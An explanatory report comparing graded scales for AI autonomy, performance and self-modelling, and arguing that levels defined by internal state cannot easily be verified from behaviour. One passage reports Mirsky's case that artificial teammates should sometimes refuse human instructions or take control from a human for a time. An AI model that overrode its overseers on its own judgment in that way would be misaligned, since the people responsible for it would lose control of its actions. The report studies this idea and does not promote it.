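# Graded maturity scales for AI systems: why levels defined by internal state and self-modelling are hard to verify

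## What levels of AI autonomy and capability grade

A graded scale sorts AI systems into ordered levels, usually numbered, by how much of some property they have. Engineers graded factory automation this way in the 1950s and undersea robots in the 1970s, and *INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, lists later scales for cars, ships, aircraft, mines and hospitals. The newest scales grade AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a request through a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing files. Two scales that both run from 0 to 5 can grade different properties, and the evidence needed to check a claimed level depends on the property.

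A software company's coding agent might read a bug report, edit files and run the tests on its own, then wait for an engineer's approval before its change goes into the shared code. It might also handle bugs of this kind better than nine in ten skilled programmers. Its level depends on the scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) has ten levels, and the approval step is at Level 5 because the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five levels, and the agent is at the fourth because its user only has to approve the change. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades performance from 0 to 5 against skilled adults. On that scale the agent is at Level 3, "Expert", within one narrow field.

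Now the company switches off the approval step. The agent jumps to Level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and moves towards the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Its performance level stays the same. The company has changed a setting in the software around the trained network, but not the network itself.

A level can refer to at least four kinds of property. The first is the division of work between human and machine, meaning who plans, decides, acts and monitors. The second is performance, or how well the system does a task compared with people or a fixed standard. The third is permission, or what a deployment lets the system do, regardless of what it is capable of doing. The fourth is internal make-up, meaning what information the system holds and how that information shapes its behaviour, as in scales that reserve their upper levels for systems with an accurate model of themselves.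 Division of work and permission are easy to confuse. If the company lets the agent merge its own changes but the agent keeps asking first, its permission has grown while the division of work is unchanged. An outsider can, at least in principle, observe the division of work, measure performance and look up permissions, but nobody can observe internal make-up as directly.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up to do it. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model as deployed, with its instructions, tools, memory and limits. The scaffold, which testers often call a harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act.

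All the scales discussed here are ordinal, meaning that they rank systems but don't measure the distances between levels. *Levels of AGI* places Level 2 at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 at the 90th and Level 4 at the 99th, but the level numbers don't show which step is bigger. Averaging levels doesn't make sense either, so an agent at Level 2 for half its work and Level 4 for the rest is not a Level 3 agent.

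### Scales for the division of work

Sheridan and Verplank wrote about people who steer underwater vehicles and their robot arms from a distance, with a computer in between. The list that most readers know is a later wording, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. At Level 1 the computer gives no help. At Levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At Level 5 it carries out that one option if the human approves, and at Level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From Level 7 the computer acts by itself. It always reports afterwards at Level 7, only if asked at Level 8, and only if it decides to at Level 9. At Level 10 it ignores the human altogether. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the human at Level 1 of the original list does the whole job up to the point where the computer carries out the decision,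 so a citation of "Level 1" needs to specify the version.

An observer could place a system at most of these levels using a log of who proposed each action, who approved it and who was told about it. Level 9 is harder to identify because it helps to know the system's internal rule for reporting unprompted when distinguishing a computer that reports when it "decides to" from one that reports only when asked.

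One number for a whole job also hides which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore split the work into four stages (getting information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which can have its own degree of automation. The coding agent gathers and analyses information alone and needs a human only at the end. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman makes a deeper objection. He argues that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that every gain in automation is a loss of human control, and he wants designers to aim for a lot of both. Suppose the coding agent works unaided for hours while an engineer watches a live feed and can stop it or undo any step. The list puts it at Level 7, above a Level 6 system that gives a human ten seconds to veto an action, even though the engineer plainly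 has more control than the person with the veto.

The best-known scale of this kind is for cars. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an engineering standards body, defines six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). The levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which ANSI (2018) explains as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding strategic choices. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* describes Levels 1 to 5 in plain words. A Level 1 system continuously helps with steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, with the driver still responsible. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a human must be available to take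 over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to be ready, provided the car is within its intended conditions. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to particular conditions.

A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may both steer and brake for themselves on the same stretch of motorway. They differ in what the person in the driver's seat is supposed to do. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's version of the SAE role table, says that the Level 2 driver supervises the system and intervenes as necessary, while the person in a Level 3 car becomes a "fallback-ready user" once the system is engaged. Video of the road and the steering wheel would not show these duties.

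The line between Levels 4 and 5 is even harder to observe, because no single trip can show it. A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi sees an empty driver's seat and a car that needs no help, and a Level 5 car would look the same on that ride. Waymo itself classifies the system as Level 4 in its published safety research, because the system is designed only for certain places, road types and weather, known as its operational design domain. Engadget notes that Waymo's sixth-generation system can handle a wider range of conditions, including extreme winter weather, but is still Level 4 because it still has limits. A driving system can therefore improve a great deal without moving up a level. In May 2026, Waymo suspended or restricted some of its operations after its cars encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio.

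Feng and colleagues ask of AI agents what SAE asks of cars, namely what remains for the human to do. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they hold everything else fixed. One model, one set of tools, one computer and one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) run through all five levels:

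- At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does it, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when called on.
- At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The two share out the tasks of a common plan, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment.
- At L3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out the work and comes back for preferences and direction. The user can comment and pause it, and may have no way to take control.
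- At L4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only about things it cannot settle alone, such as a login, a missing access key or the sign-off on a consequential step.
- At L5 the user is an *observer*, with activity logs to read and an emergency off-switch.

These levels differ mostly in the controls built into the product, so a tester can learn a good deal by trying them, for example by checking whether there is a button to take over or whether the agent stops at a login screen. This is an advantage over the SAE scale. But Shneiderman's difficulty also arises here. Many conceivable agents would need no user involvement but still let the user take control at any time. Such an agent has the user involvement of L5 and the controls of L2, so no level describes it.

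Morris and colleagues also have a separate autonomy scale with six levels: no AI, and AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The labels are easy to confuse with those of Feng and colleagues, whose consultant is the user rather than the AI. The coding agent is hard to place on this scale too. Morris and colleagues give programming with a code-generating model as an example of Level 2, where the AI plays a substantial part but only when a human calls on it. However, an agent that leads the work and asks a person for feedback fits their wording for Level 4.

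### Scales for performance

Morris and colleagues grade performance on a grid, with depth of skill in the rows and breadth in the columns. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. Levels 2 to 5 are "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than every human). Summaries of the earlier text, such as the one in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), call Level 4 "Virtuoso". The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly bounded task, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman and narrow. A general system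 is rated by the minimum level it reaches over most tasks, so the chat models of September 2023 were Level 1, because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks.

To assign a level to a general system, an observer would need a list of tasks, scores from a sample of skilled adults and a rule for how many tasks are enough. The paper proposes no benchmark and leaves the required share of tasks open, beyond a guess that it will be very high and probably below 100%. Ruling a level out is easier, since it takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks), credits the grid with stating exactly what role autonomy plays in it. It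 also finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification and that no set procedure governs revisions to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Anyone redoing the 2023 ratings for a current model would have to make most of these decisions alone.

The grid deliberately excludes a system's internal make-up. The first of Morris and colleagues' six principles defines AGI by capabilities rather than processes, so a system need not think or understand as humans do to qualify. They chose this approach because what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and there is no agreed method for detecting properties such as consciousness. In a footnote, they allow that research into the inner workings of networks may one day make process-based measures possible. Their account still requires something close to self-knowledge, because a general system has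 to know when to ask for help and must therefore be aware of the limits of its own abilities. They treat this awareness as another skill to test from outside, by comparing a model's predicted performance on a task with its actual performance.

| Scale | What it grades | Levels | What an observer would have to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Division of work over a decision | 1–10 | Who proposes and who approves, how long any veto lasts, and when the computer reports |
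| SAE | Division of the driving task | 0–5 | Who steers and brakes, whose duty it is to watch or take over, and the conditions the design covers |
| Morris and colleagues, performance | Performance, narrow or general | 0–5 | Scores on an agreed set of tasks beside those of skilled adults |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Division of work in an interaction | 0–5 | Who starts the exchange and who leads it |
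| Feng and colleagues | The part that the design leaves to the user | 1–5 | Which controls the user has, and when the agent stops to ask |

Porter and colleagues think one number cannot cover all this, so they replace the single level with eight separate ones. Two concern independence from human operators, and the other six cover the system's design, the breadth and depth of what it does, and how varied and changeable its surroundings are. Each runs from 0 to 5, which allows 6⁸, or 1,679,616, different profiles. Most of these profiles will never exist as products, but the number gives some idea of how much information a single level leaves out.

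### What exactly gets the level

If one model with one set of tools can run at all five levels, as Feng and colleagues demonstrate, then every scale that grades the division of work applies to the deployed system rather than to the model alone. Calling a model "L4" is incomplete without saying how it is deployed.

A system's performance can depend on its user as well as on the model. Morris and colleagues tend to treat it as a property of the model alone. They rate potential, so a system has to be shown to do the tasks but does not have to be deployed. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert", because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but add that in practice it may be only "Competent", because most users cannot write the prompts that get the best out of it. Their evidence includes marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts. For agents, the scaffold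 makes this problem bigger. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test agents, notes that the cost of running an agent varies with its scaffold and that existing evaluations fail to account for this.

They also report that the word "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A company that reports a level for "our agent" therefore tells readers little unless it also names the model, scaffold, tools and approval settings.

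Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and people can easily take a test of one property as evidence for another. Most agent benchmarks count completed tasks. Feng and colleagues point out that such a score is a poor guide to autonomy, because a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capability. They propose an assisted evaluation, which starts the agent with no human help and adds help each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This is closer to a measure of autonomy, but the result depends on both how the agent divides the work with its user and how good it is at the work. For example, a weak agent that ships with logs, an off-switch and no other controls is L5 by definition, but it would fail the first round, and the testers would then have to offer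 approvals and advice that it has no means of accepting.

### What people use levels for

Companies use levels to describe products, and people can misread them in opposite ways. Porter and colleagues cite research which found that the name "Autopilot", used for a car at SAE Level 2, made users think the system safer than they had reason to. A Level 2 driver is supposed to supervise the whole time, but one who makes this mistake may stop watching. The opposite error is to assume that a system is low-risk because it is "just" a Level 1 or 2, although the level doesn't measure how unpredictable its surroundings are. Carmakers have also invented "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which SAE does not define, to get round uncertainty about where Level 3 begins in regulation. The confusion may be greater with AI agents, since users often have no published level to go by. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026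 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

AI developers use levels to govern themselves. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and tied the dangerous capabilities at each level to containment and deployment measures. Under such a policy, a model rated one level too low gets weaker protection than the developer itself thinks necessary. Feng and colleagues warn of a subtler mistake in frameworks that set their thresholds by what a system can do autonomously. Suppose an L5 agent earns money entirely by itself, and an L4 agent fails at the same task only because it needs one approval from a user. A test without a user rates the L4 agent as safer, but in real use somebody clicks "approve", so the two agents pose about the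 same risk.

Some US states have also written the SAE levels into legislation, Porter and colleagues report, while in Britain the minister in charge of the bill that became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act told Parliament that the levels lacked the precision needed for technical standards. The same level number can also mean different things in different industries. A Level 3 car on the SAE scale has a human ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not, so a port official who knew only the SAE scale would wrongly expect someone at the controls.

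## Scales that define levels by internal state and self-modelling

Two coding agents can have the same controls, approval settings and test scores and still belong at different levels on some scales, because those scales are meant to grade what is inside the agent. Internal state is information inside a system that affects its later behaviour, such as a stored goal or a record of the last failed test. A self-model is information a system holds about itself (its abilities, limits, present state or identity) and can use in deciding what to do. Five scales published between 2008 and 2026 have levels that seem to require one or both. They differ in where they place a self-model in the order, and most don't specify what would count as having one.

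### Levels built from parts

*ConsScale* (Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel, 2008) names the parts of an agent in more detail than the other scales do. It ranks artificial agents on 13 levels of consciousness, from −1 ("Disembodied") to 11 ("Super-Conscious"), and uses "consciousness" to mean a set of functions such as attention, planning and emotion. According to the *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on the scale's website, Conscious Robots, the levels make no claim about subjective experience.

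A level 2 agent reacts by fixed rules. A level 3 agent also has a memory and senses its own body, a level 4 agent can direct its attention, and a level 5 agent can switch between several goals. The Conscious Robots glossary labels each part of an agent with a letter, and the letter I stands for a "Mechanism for the representation of the self".

Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness* introduces the self in stages. Level 6 agents have "feelings", which here means representations of what an emotion has done to the agent's body, and they keep a "precise and updated map" of their own shape and posture, but the self is still only an "implicit symbol". Level 7, "Self-Conscious", has an "explicit symbol for the self, which enables self-recognition", and the agent can now include itself in its plans. Roughly, a delivery robot that slows down when its battery runs low has at most an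 implicit symbol, whereas one that can work out that going upstairs first would leave it without enough charge to get back must have something in its plan that stands for itself.

The reference test for level 7 is the mirror test, in which an animal or a robot has to recognise its own reflection. In *AI Awareness* (2025), a review of how AI systems represent themselves and their surroundings, Li, Shi and colleagues question using this test as the only criterion. The test also covers little of what level 7 requires. Conscious Robots lists seven skills for the level, and three of them are representations of how the self relates to perception, to action and to feelings. A tester can't observe these representations directly, and has to infer them from behaviour or examine the agent's internal workings.

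Arrabales Moreno and colleagues ask for evidence of both architecture and behaviour. They assign the three lowest levels by architecture alone, but an agent reaches a higher level only if it also shows the behaviour of that level and every level below it. They hold that observing behaviour is not enough to establish human-like consciousness. Inspecting the architecture would not be enough either, at least near the top of the scale, because levels 9 and 10 have the same architecture and differ only in how far culture has shaped the agent's mind. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues leave the concrete tests for levels 2 to 11 to future work, and could not envisage a conclusive one for level 11.

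The FAQ gives an example rating for a bot that plays the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. The bot has six of the ten skills for level 4 and two of the five for level 5, but it is a level 3 agent because it lacks the other four level 4 skills. Its numerical score is 2.69, compared with 2.22 for a pure level 3 agent and at least 12.21 for a level 4 agent.

### Levels built from knowledge

Engineers of networked computers took up self-awareness for a practical reason. *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (2015) describes systems made of many subsystems, each with its own goals, that have to keep working through failures and changes of goal that nobody foresaw. Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014), in *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*, with Peter Lewis among the co-authors, define five levels of self-awareness for a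 node, meaning one member of such a network:

- A *stimulus-aware* node "has knowledge of stimuli" and can respond to them, but cannot tell where they come from and has no knowledge of past or future ones.
- An *interaction-aware* node knows that its own actions provoke reactions from other nodes and from its environment.
- A *time-aware* node has knowledge of "historical and/or likely future phenomena", for example through a memory or a forecast.
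- A *goal-aware* node has knowledge of its current goals, preferences and constraints.
- A *meta-self-aware* node has "knowledge of its own level(s) of awareness" and of how elaborately it exercises them, so it can weigh what a level costs against what it brings. It might switch from an expensive forecasting method to a cheap one when the forecast matters less.

All of these definitions depend on what counts as "knowledge". For goals, Chen and colleagues require a node to know the goal "in such a way that it can reason about it", so a goal that is only implicit in the node's design does not make it goal-aware. Suppose one programmer writes a rule that adds a server whenever replies take longer than a second. The rule serves the goal of fast replies, but that goal is not written down anywhere in the system. Another programmer stores the one-second limit as a target and lets the system work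 out how to meet it. The two systems could behave identically for months, until someone changed the target to half a second. The system with the stored target could then adapt, while the other would need a new rule.

The five levels probably do not form an ordered scale. Stimulus-awareness is a prerequisite for the rest, but a node can be interaction-aware without being time-aware. *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems* (2020) puts time before interaction and calls the five "capabilities". Chen and colleagues also advise designers to include only the kinds of awareness with an identified benefit, because the others add overhead. A meta-self-aware node is therefore not necessarily a better product than a time-aware one, although someone used to the SAE levels for cars might assume it is.

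Arend Hintze, an AI researcher at Michigan State University, also sorts systems by what they represent. His essay for The Conversation, reprinted by Robohub as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), starts with Type I, reactive machines. One example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which chose its moves from the current position and ignored almost everything before it. Type II machines have a limited memory. Self-driving cars, for example, track the speed and direction of other cars but do not keep these observations as experience to learn from. Type III machines would represent other agents and understand that they have thoughts and feelings. Type IV machines would "form representations about themselves".

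Hintze gives no example of Type III or Type IV and no test for either. He also treats self-awareness and consciousness as the same thing, so Type IV combines a claim an engineer could at least investigate with one that nobody knows how to check. Li and colleagues separate the two, writing that having a computational self-model is not the same as having the subjective self-awareness of a human.

The order of Hintze's types conflicts with ConsScale. Hintze presents self-awareness as an extension of theory of mind, the understanding that others have thoughts and feelings, so a machine models others first and itself second. ConsScale puts modelling the self at level 7 and modelling other selves at level 8, following a theory of child development in which "I know I know" comes before "I know you know". An agent that models itself but no one else could reach level 7 on ConsScale if it also met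 the lower levels, but it would fit none of Hintze's types. Either order might be right for humans, but neither Hintze nor Arrabales Moreno and colleagues show that machines have to follow it.

### Mirsky's third level in two wordings

Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that artificial teammates should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog refuses to walk its handler into traffic. The paper adapts the levels of driving automation to these teammates. An L0 machine repeats fixed motions, like a factory arm. An L1 machine supports what a human does, like a grammar checker that suggests corrections, and an L2 machine handles well-defined sub-tasks alone, like a robot vacuum. An L3 agent is fully autonomous in some conditions. An L4 agent is fully autonomous continuously, though a human can override it, and an L5 agent is fully autonomous in all conditions.

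Most of this concerns how work is divided, and an observer could check much of it. L3 is harder to check, because the agent has "the autonomy to decide when to transfer control back to a human". Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

Mirsky's definition of L3 does not mention the robot knowing its own limits, though people can read it as requiring this. That requirement comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which Mirsky co-authored. *Agents of Chaos* says an L3 agent can "recognize when a situation exceeds its competence" and hand over on its own initiative. It places the agents it studied at L2 because they lacked the "self-model required" to do this reliably.

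The change of wording affects which systems qualify. One surgical robot might call the surgeon whenever a sensor detects more than a set amount of blood, because its manufacturer wrote that rule. Another might estimate, from its record on similar wounds, how likely it is to close the current one, and call the surgeon when the odds are poor. When the wound bleeds heavily, both robots stop, and the surgeon sees the same behavior from each. On a generous reading, both meet Mirsky's definition, since each starts the transfer. Only the robot that estimates its chances clearly meets the definition in *Agents of Chaos*.

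The companion scale for disobedience in Mirsky's paper does require self-knowledge. An L3 agent on this scale takes control *from* the human for a limited time, and to do this it has to reason about where it can perform "at a super-human level". It therefore needs some estimate of its own skill and the human's.

### Internal levels on a behavioural scale

ConsScale openly asks about the inside of an agent. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, sets out to avoid doing so. Self-Awareness is one of the scale's seven dimensions, each of which runs from 0 to 5. Every level from 1 upwards has a threshold test, a yes-or-no criterion that a system must meet to get the level, and Presgraves promises that raters can apply the rubric "without access to the system's underlying architecture or source code". These are the tests for Self-Awareness:

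| Level | Threshold test |
|---|---|
| 1, Responsive | "System possesses no internal model of its capabilities or identity." |
| 2, Conditioned | "System recites hardcoded facts about its identity and limitations." |
| 3, Contextual | "System accurately models its current state and contextual capabilities." |
| 4, Self-Directed | The system "actively defends a coherent, continuous identity" and also "reflects on its own cognition". |
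| 5, Sovereign | "System possesses full introspective access to its architecture and modifies its self-model." |

Level 1 requires that a system have no internal model of its capabilities or identity. A rater cannot confirm this by asking a chatbot about itself, because a chatbot that gives no useful answer may still have a self-model, and its operator may have told it not to discuss the subject. The criterion also fails to separate level 1 from level 0, because a calculator meets it, and Presgraves uses a calculator as an example of level 0.

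Level 5 has the opposite problem. Introspection means reporting on one's own internal state by drawing on that state rather than inferring it from general knowledge. To confirm that a system has full introspective access to its architecture, a rater would need to know the architecture, which the rubric is supposed to make unnecessary. Even a perfect description would not prove that the system has this access, because it might have read the description in its technical documentation.

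The wording of level 4 is partly behavioural. A rater can see a chatbot insist on its name and history when a user tries to talk it out of them, but a single line in its instructions could produce the same behaviour. "Reflects on its own cognition" could mean that the system writes about its thinking or that it actually examines it. Presgraves's full rubric adds observable indicators for each level, which may well help raters agree, but raters can agree about an indicator and still be wrong about the internal model named in the threshold test.

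The line between levels 2 and 3 probably matters most in practice, because many deployed systems can give accurate answers about themselves. Suppose a user asks a coding agent whether it can merge its own changes into the shared code. The agent repeats a sentence from its instructions, "An engineer must approve every merge". Another agent looks up its current approval setting and reports the result. Both correctly answer no, but the first is at level 2 and the second is at level 3. A third agent might have neither the sentence nor access to the setting, and answer no because most coding agents described in its training data need approval. Li and colleagues report a general caution of this kind from other researchers, who argue that apparent self-awareness could come from sophisticated pattern recognition.

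If the companies switch off the approval step, the agent that checks its setting will answer yes, while the one with the written sentence will still answer no. A tester who could change the setting could tell them apart. But the second agent's company can easily write a script that updates the sentence whenever the setting changes. Its agent will then answer correctly before and after the switch while still repeating text it was given.

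It isn't clear which level this agent should now have. "Hardcoded" suggests fixed facts, but this agent's facts change. The level depends largely on what is being rated. The trained model only recites the facts, but the system, which includes the script, holds accurate and current information about itself. Presgraves's tests refer to the "system", which favours level 3. Someone who thinks an agent must build its own self-model would say level 2, and further conversation with the agent wouldn't settle the disagreement.

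### Five claims in one phrase

"Has a self-model" can mean up to five different things when said of a system. This breakdown is new to this report, and none of the five scales uses it, but it helps compare them.

1. *The system holds information about itself.* This is the weakest claim. A coding agent with its version number in a settings file meets it.
2. *The information is correct.* The version number may be out of date, or the agent may be worse at debugging than its description suggests.
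3. *The information comes from the system's own state.* An agent that checks its approval setting meets this claim. One that repeats a sentence from its developer does not, even if the sentence is true.
4. *The information changes behaviour.* Li and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a subsystem that monitors the car's operation and reports errors but cannot alter what the car does. The car has information about itself and makes no use of it in driving.
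5. *The system revises the information when it changes.* If a company replaces the model behind its coding agent with a weaker one, the agent should start asking for help sooner.

Most of these can be true or false independently of the others. For example, an agent might have an accurate, up-to-date estimate of its own error rate but ignore it, or hold a false belief about its limits and act on it every time.

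Applied to one level from each scale, the breakdown gives this result:

| Level | Holds information | Correct | From its own state | Changes behaviour | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsScale, level 7 | Yes, a "model of self" | For the body, through level 6 | Partly, through feelings that register changes in the body | Yes, the agent plans with itself as an actor | For the body, through level 6 |
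| Computational self-awareness, meta-self-aware | Yes, about its kinds of awareness | Implied by "knowledge" | Yes, this knowledge has internal sources | Possible but not required | Not stated |
| Hintze, Type IV | Yes | Implied by "know" | Not stated | Only in predicting the feelings of others | Not stated |
| Mirsky, L3, as worded by Shapira and colleagues | Implied | Implied by "recognize" | Suggested by "monitoring" its boundaries | Yes, the agent hands over control | Not stated |
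| Presgraves, Self-Awareness, level 3 | Yes | Yes, "accurately" | Not stated | Not stated | Implied by "current" |

All five levels share their least demanding claim but have little else in common. Presgraves's level 3 explicitly requires accuracy but doesn't require the system to act on the information, so an agent that correctly reports being bad at database work could still pass even if it then took on a database job. L3 as worded in *Agents of Chaos* is almost the reverse. It requires the handover, and a manufacturer's list of the robot's weak points might be enough to trigger that.

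The meta-self-aware level leaves out behaviour for a different reason. Chen and colleagues use a separate term, "self-expression", for what a node does on the basis of its awareness. Calling a node meta-self-aware describes only what it knows, so a buyer who wants the node to act on that knowledge has to ask for self-expression as well.

The rule for combining levels also changes what a level implies. In ConsScale, an agent must meet the requirements of every lower level, so a level 7 agent must have the precise and updated body map required at level 6. Presgraves assigns the highest level whose threshold test the evidence satisfies, without requiring a level 4 system to pass the test for level 3. A companion chatbot that firmly defends its identity and talks fluently about its thoughts might therefore get level 4 even if it is wrong about which tools it has.

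### Capabilities or processes

Scales based on internal state and self-modelling conflict with Morris and colleagues' principle that levels should rest on capabilities, which are easier to measure, and not on processes. Supporters of internal criteria can reply that most people want to use a level to predict what a system will do, including in situations nobody has tested, rather than to measure its past behaviour.

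The two surgical robots illustrate the reply's merit. Suppose the tissue starts to tear in an unusual way, with no bleeding. The robot with the blood rule carries on, because its rule doesn't cover the case. The robot that consults its record has at least a chance of detecting that it has never closed a wound like this one. A scale based on the earlier operations would have put them at the same level. Lewis, Bellman and colleagues similarly claim in *Towards a framework for the levels and aspects of self-aware computing systems* that more self-awareness can help a system prepare to adapt in unknown environments.

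But the self-model helps only if it is also accurate in the new situation. If the robot mistakes the torn tissue for an ordinary cut, it will estimate its chances as excellent and continue with as little hesitation as the other robot. Evaluators therefore have to show both that the robot has a self-model and that its estimates are accurate on unfamiliar wounds, which requires more operations, or at least simulated ones. Meeting the internal criterion is a reason to expect better conduct, but the strength of that reason depends on the evidence that the self-model is accurate outside the tested range.

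Another argument for examining a system's internal state is that the same action can come from a fixed rule or from the system's own direction. Presgraves contrasts a program that posts a quote every hour with one that wakes up periodically and expresses whatever its internal state produces. A reader who saw one post from each might not notice a difference. Presgraves proposes a test for periods when a system is idle, but concedes that while a user is working with it, no strictly observable test separates genuine self-direction from "sophisticated rule-following". Verifying a level that depends on this distinction requires finding out where the action came from.

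I doubt that access to the code would always settle whether a system is acting from internal state or following a rule, though. Presgraves mentions systems driven by weighted internal triggers, which fit either description. For example, a companion program might message its user when a stored "loneliness" number passes 0.8. An engineer who can read every line of the program would know exactly why it sent the message, but couldn't classify it until the scale's author defined the two terms more precisely.

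Apart from the difficulty of measurement, the best argument against internal criteria is that a system can score lower on them because it is built differently. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that ConsScale follows one line through a virtually infinite range of possible agents, and they defend that choice on the ground that human evolution is the most advanced example we know of building a conscious agent. This defence suits a research programme that aims at human-like minds, but not the rating of a coding agent. Level 6 requires background emotions, so a coding agent without them could plan perfectly around its own limits and never get past level 5, even though its users would have little reason to care about the missing emotions.

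Morris and colleagues' test of self-knowledge compares a system's predicted performance with its actual performance, so it directly checks whether the system's information about its abilities is correct. Testers can also watch when the system asks for help, which gives some evidence of whether that information affects its behaviour, and repeat the comparison after an upgrade to see whether its estimates have changed to match. A capability scale could therefore include much of what people mean by a self-model.

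It would leave out where the information comes from. As long as the company's script keeps the coding agent's instructions up to date, users lose nothing if the agent merely repeats them. When the script fails, the agent will tell a user that every merge needs an engineer's approval even though it is allowed to merge by itself. The competitor's agent checks the setting, so it does not depend on the script. The engineers who built the two agents know where each gets its information, so they can use a level defined by internal state as a design specification. An outsider has only the agents' answers, which are the same until the script fails.

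## Theory: what behaviour can prove about internal structure

Two machines that check parity, meaning whether a string of 1s and 0s contains an odd or even number of 1s, are a much smaller example of what happens with coding agents that give the same answers until a script fails. The first machine reads the string digit by digit and stores a single bit, which starts at "even" and flips whenever the machine reads a 1. The second looks up the whole string at once in a table that gives the answer for every string of one, two or three digits, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries. When the input is 101, the first machine's bit flips to "odd", stays there through the 0 and flips back to "even". The second machine finds 101 in its table and returns "even".

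A tester who tries all 14 strings gets correct answers from both machines, although only the first has an internal state that it updates as it works. The machines differ on four-digit strings. The first still answers correctly, but the second, a lookup table, has no entry for 1011 or any other string of that length. If its builder makes it answer "even" whenever it finds no entry, it will be wrong about 8 of the 16 four-digit strings.

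The builder can then add the 16 strings of length four to the table, and the tester can move on to length five. For any fixed length, some table passes every test up to that length, so those tests can't prove that a machine keeps a running bit. But a table covering every string up to length n needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 entries, which is more than two million at length 20, while a machine that keeps a running bit needs only that one bit. Much of the theoretical argument about behaviour and internal structure is over which of these two facts should matter more.

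### A conversation from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block applied the idea of a table to conversation. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. Suppose programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout. The list is enormous but finite, since people can type only so much in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them as one particular person would, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.

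The machine would pass for Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a position he calls psychologism. Philosophers now call his machine "Blockhead", and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it to distinguish imitating intelligent behaviour from having the internal processing that goes with it.

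Block's machine is also a good test case for self-models. If an interrogator asks what it is bad at, it gives Aunt Bertha's answer, perhaps that she has never been able to sing. The reply is sensible, but it describes Aunt Bertha rather than the machine. The programmers could instead record true answers, such as that the machine works from a list, but that information would come from them rather than from the machine checking itself. Block also allows them to reprogram the machine periodically to keep it up to date with current events. The company's script does much the same for its coding agent when it updates the sentence about merging.

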